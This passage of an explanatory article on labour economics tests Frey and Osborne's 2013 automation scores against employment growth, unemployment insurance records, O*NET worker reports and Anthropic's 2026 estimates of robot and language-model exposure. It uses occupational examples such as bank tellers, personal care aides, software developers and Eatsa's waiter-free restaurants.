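Employment in an occupation depends on customer demand as well as on what machines can do. If a machine makes workers more productive, the price of what they produce may fall and customers may buy more of it. *Are new technologies changing the nature of work?*, from the Canadian policy institute IRPP, gives the example of bank tellers, whose automation probability in the 2013 predictions was 0.98. Technology reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but banks opened more branches and the total number of tellers rose.

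Demand can also grow for other reasons. Online shopping increased the volume of goods warehouses handled, which probably explains why the number of freight and stock labourers rose by 27.5 percent when the BLS had projected a slight fall. Handel warned that this demand may protect the jobs only temporarily. If online shopping stops growing while warehouses continue to automate, employment there could start to fall, even after a decade of growth.

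A job may also change instead of disappearing, in which case headcounts alone would miss much of technology's effect on it. When software takes over some tasks, an employer can give workers more of the others. Lawyers, for instance, spend only about 4 percent of their billed hours reviewing documents, the part of their work that Handel reported as strongly open to automation. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, examined US jobs from 2005 to 2015 and found that changes within occupations mattered more than movement between them. They also found only a weak relationship between how automatable an occupation was and how its employment changed.

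Personal care aides, who help older and disabled people with everyday activities, are the largest counterexample to the scores. The occupation scored 0.74, just inside the high-risk group, but Coelli and Borland noted that it grew from 1.14 million workers in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. An ageing population needs more care, so employment could have grown even if machines had taken over part of the work. The score may also have been too high. Handel listed personal care aides, roofers and models among the occupations that Frey and Osborne had implausibly classified as highly automatable. Employment figures cannot show whether strong demand or a mistaken score explains the growth, because either could produce it.

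Since 2019, the BLS has combined personal care aides with home health aides in its projections data, so researchers can no longer track the two occupations separately there. Home health aides scored 0.39 in the 2013 study, which put them in the middle band, and the study has no single score for the combined occupation. That occupation had 3.4 million jobs in 2019, making it the fourth largest in the country.

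## Tests against unemployment, reported automation and machine capability

Employment figures can miss both job losses and changes within a job. Workers may lose their jobs even while their occupation grows, if employers replace people who cannot use a new machine with people who can. Researchers have therefore compared the 2013 scores with unemployment records and with workers' reports of how automated their jobs are. The scores can also be compared with more recent estimates of what robots and language models can do.

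### Unemployment benefit claims

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used monthly records from the unemployment insurance offices of the US states for 2010 to 2020. These records show the last occupation of people receiving benefits, which the usual state unemployment figures leave out. For each broad occupational group in each state and month, Frank and colleagues calculated:

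unemployment risk = benefit recipients / (benefit recipients + employed workers)

If a state has 5 former construction workers on benefits for every 95 in work, the unemployment risk in construction is 5 percent.

An occupation's share of employment predicted this risk poorly. The correlation between the two was only −0.13 across all groups and states, and in some places they rose together. In Nebraska, the correlation for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.86. An occupation can therefore add jobs while more of its workers go on benefits, so the growth of many high-risk occupations does not show that their workers were safe.

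But the 2013 scores did not predict unemployment risk either. Frank and colleagues compared them with 11 other measures of exposure to computers, robots or AI:

| What the model includes | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| 2013 score alone | 0.001 |
| Arntz and colleagues' score alone | 0.107 |
| All 12 exposure scores | 0.298 |
| Education, skills, state, year and month | 0.574 |
| Education, skills, state, year and month, plus all 12 scores | 0.755 |

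*Models of unemployment risk in US states, 2010 to 2020, from Frank and colleagues.*

The 2023 preprint by Frank and colleagues had nearly the same results, with 0.1 percent for the 2013 score and 29.1 percent for all the scores together.

A low figure is partly to be expected, because an occupation's score stays the same from month to month and so cannot explain why unemployment rises in a recession or falls in the summer. But the score from Arntz and colleagues, who had reworked the 2013 estimates, was also constant over time, and it explained about a hundred times as much.

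The test's use of broad occupational groups is a more serious problem. Telemarketers (0.99) and sales engineers (0.0041) both count as sales workers in these data, so averaging scores within a group removes much of the detail Frey and Osborne were trying to add. The result is strong evidence that the scores do not sort broad groups by unemployment risk, but it provides little evidence about how well they sort individual occupations.

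Frank and colleagues interpreted the improvement from 0.574 to 0.755 as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledged that their study could not establish cause. The 2013 score accounts for little of that improvement. In the full model its coefficient was negative, so groups with higher scores had slightly lower unemployment risk than otherwise similar groups. The measures overlap so much that the sign of a single coefficient is weak evidence, but a successful prediction would produce a positive one. The data also begin three years before the 2013 study came out, during the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and end in the first year of the pandemic. Many people lost work in those years for reasons unrelated to machines.

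The scores did somewhat better at predicting changes in the work itself. Frank and colleagues tracked the skills required in about 700 occupations across successive editions of O*NET, and found that skills changed more in occupations with higher 2013 scores. The relationship was weak for every measure they tried. Even the best one, which was not the 2013 score, added only 5.7 percentage points to the variance explained. Together, the measures explained 61.1 percent more of the variance, in relative terms, than a baseline model did. The link between the scores and skill change fits the idea that automation often changes a job without eliminating it. However, O*NET updates each occupation only about every five years, and the skills a job requires can change for many reasons other than automation.

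### How automated workers say their jobs are

O*NET also asks workers, "How automated is your current job?", on a scale from 1 (not at all automated) to 5 (completely automated). *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, 2024) compared the average answers in the 2011 and 2023 editions for 397 occupations that O*NET had updated since 2016. These answers are closer than employment figures to what Frey and Osborne were estimating, because they can show automation even where nobody has lost a job.

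| What the model includes | R² for the 2023 level | R² for the change, 2011–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 score alone | 0.105 | 0.000 |
| 2011 level alone | 0.459 | 0.271 |
| 2013 score and 2011 level | 0.477 | 0.296 |

*Models of reported automation in 397 US occupations, from Sampson.*

Occupations with higher scores in the 2013 study were more automated in 2023, but mostly because they had already been more automated in 2011. The scores alone explained none of the change between those years. Assuming that every occupation would keep its 2011 rank would have predicted automation in 2023 much better than the scores did.

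The scores do explain a little of the change in reported automation among occupations with the same starting level. Among these, an occupation with a score of 1 has a predicted 2023 level 0.189 points higher than one with a score of 0. This difference is small on a five-point scale, but chance would rarely produce it (p < 0.001). It doesn't show up in the comparison that ignores starting levels because high-scoring occupations tended to start out more automated, and reported automation tended to fall in occupations that started out more automated.

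Sampson suggested either that the easiest automation had already happened in those occupations or that AI was now reaching more skilled work. Some of the fall is probably a statistical effect. O*NET surveyed an average of about 32 people per occupation, so an occupation whose respondents happened to give unusually high answers the first time would probably have a lower average the next time, even if nothing had changed.

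The period Sampson measured also matches the predictions only loosely. The two surveys of an occupation were 11.6 years apart on average, and some answers in the 2011 edition were already several years old. Part of the change therefore happened before Frey and Osborne published their scores, and all of it happened before most employers had access to capable language models.

Reported automation went down in 243 of the 397 occupations and up in 151. It seems unlikely that most American jobs really became less automated over this period. Sampson offered two explanations. People may have raised their standards, so that someone who once counted a word processor as automation now sees it as ordinary equipment. The most automated jobs may also have left the survey, because O*NET can only question people who still do the work.

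This second problem could make the 2013 scores look worse than they are. If machines took over the most automated workplaces in a high-scoring occupation, the remaining workers would have the least automated jobs, and the survey would show a decline in automation. The survey is therefore useful for studying partial automation but unreliable for measuring the complete automation that the 2013 labels described.

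Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson had used the same O*NET question in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), with 1,505 reports on 832 occupations from 1999 to 2019. They tested two measures of vulnerability, the 2013 probability of computerisation and the "suitability for machine learning" scores by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Together with pay and employment, these measures explained about 15 percent of the variation in reported automation. A set of 25 O*NET job characteristics explained about 55 percent, and adding the vulnerability measures raised that figure very little. The comparison somewhat favours these characteristics, since Scholl and Hanson chose them from 251 for how well they predicted the answers.

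Scholl and Hanson's other result is more of a problem for the 2013 study. They found that the job characteristics that best predicted automation had stayed the same for twenty years and reflected older kinds of automation. Frey and Osborne had argued that machine learning would extend automation beyond routine work. If this had happened by 2019, different characteristics should have begun to predict automation. Scholl and Hanson also found that increases in automation predicted neither lower pay nor lower employment. The study period ends before language models came into wide use, so these results cannot rule out a later change.

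### What robots can do, and at what price

Comparing the scores with what machines can do tests them more directly than employment figures do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude language models, estimated how much of the physical work in US jobs robots could perform by September 2026. Choi's South Korean news report, *Robots can do 74% of physical work* (2026), gives further details. The researchers assessed about 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations and weighted them by working time and employment. They estimated that physical work takes up 46 percent of working hours and that robots can do 74 percent of it, or about 34 percent of all working hours.

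"Can do" covers a wide range of settings. Some robots work only in places built for them, such as assembly lines. Others need a fairly orderly site, such as a warehouse, and a few can cope with unpredictable surroundings, such as roads. Most of the 74 percent depends on limited settings. Frey and Osborne's labelling rule allowed for simplifying tasks before automating them, so this dependence counts less against the 2013 scores.

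Anthropic also estimated that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. If that rate applied after 2013, robots would already have been able to do roughly 66 percent of physical tasks when Frey and Osborne published their study that year. Most of today's robot capability would then predate their predictions, and only a small part of it could count as something they foresaw. But the rate is a long-run average, and it differs widely between kinds of work.

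The cost estimates show why machines that can do so much have had little effect on employment. Robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, as they have in the past, that share will take around 40 years to reach 10 percent. Even a further 20 percent price cut would raise it only to about 0.8 percent of working time, according to Choi. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, for instance, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the results. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. In packing, where robots can do 97 percent of the work, they can already compete on price.

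Frey and Osborne left the price of equipment out of their calculation, so the 0.3 percent figure does not contradict their scores. But judging by that figure, they seem to have been much too early in suggesting that machines would replace most transport, logistics and production workers in the near future. The forty-year estimate is uncertain because robot prices could fall faster than they have in the past, while regulation or customers' preferences could delay automation further.

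Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs with higher exposure to robots. This supports the general assumption that exposure to technology eventually affects workers. But it does not test the 2013 scores, because Anthropic used its own index and trade may have harmed many of the same manufacturing jobs.

### Language models and the order of occupations

In March 2026, Anthropic published a separate measure of exposure to language models. It combined O*NET's task lists for about 800 occupations with estimates of what the models could do and records of how people used Claude. The estimates came from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. According to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, a job's observed exposure also depends on whether people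 use Claude for its tasks at work, and is higher when they hand over a task than when they work on it with the model.

By the theoretical measure, language models could help with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative ones. In actual use, Claude covered only 33 percent of the computer and mathematical tasks. That figure leaves out work people did with other companies' models, so it probably understates overall AI use.

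The two Anthropic measures can be set beside some of the 2013 scores:

| Occupation | 2013 score | Exposure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | High, to language models |
| Taxi drivers | 0.89 | High, to robots |
| Freight and stock labourers | 0.85 | High, to robots |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | High, to robots |
| General repair workers | 0.64 | Low, to robots |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | High, to language models |
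| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | High, to language models |
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | Low, to robots |

*The 2026 column applies Anthropic's findings for a kind of work or a broad occupational group to the occupations within it.*

Anthropic rated driving and warehouse work as highly exposed to robots that are already available, so Frey and Osborne seem to have been right about what machines would be able to do in these jobs, even though employment in them held up. For driving, their 2013 scores now look more accurate than their more cautious 2023 reappraisal. Their low score for nursing also fits, since robots can do little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled environments.

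The predictions failed most clearly for computer work. Frey and Osborne gave office clerks some of the highest automation scores and software developers some of the lowest, but language models can help with nearly all the tasks in both groups. The 2013 study treated originality as protection against automation, yet language models can help with much of the work that requires it. Writers and authors scored 0.038, but Eloundou and colleagues ranked them among the occupations most exposed to language models.

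The low scores may still be right, because Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do a whole job. A model that doubles the speed of most tasks may still need a person to choose the work and check it, so a developer can have very high exposure in 2026 and still have a job that nobody can fully automate. But if the scores are supposed to show which occupations machines will affect first, ranking software developers near the end was a serious mistake.

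The low scores for work that relies on social interaction have held up better. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of job tasks, by working time, were exposed to robots or language models, and that the rest were highly interpersonal or needed physical skills that robots lack. In-person care, such as the work of recreational therapists (0.0028), probably falls mostly in the unexposed group. Conversations that can take place remotely are more exposed, as Frey and Osborne recognised in 2023.

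Waiters are harder to classify because their job combines physical work with dealing with customers. In April 2018, Osborne and Frey defended the occupation's score of 0.94 by citing Eatsa, a restaurant chain that avoided much of that work by having customers order on tablets and collect their meals from glass-fronted compartments. People still prepared the food out of sight. Eatsa had already closed all but its two San Francisco restaurants in October 2017. It closed those in 2019, renamed itself Brightloom and sold its technology to other restaurants.

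Eatsa was poor evidence that machines could replace waiters. No machine there carried plates to a table or looked after guests. The company removed table service and had customers fetch their own food, as cafeterias had done long before machine learning. Eatsa's closure does not show that waiters' jobs are safe either, since the ordering system worked and restaurants fail for many reasons.
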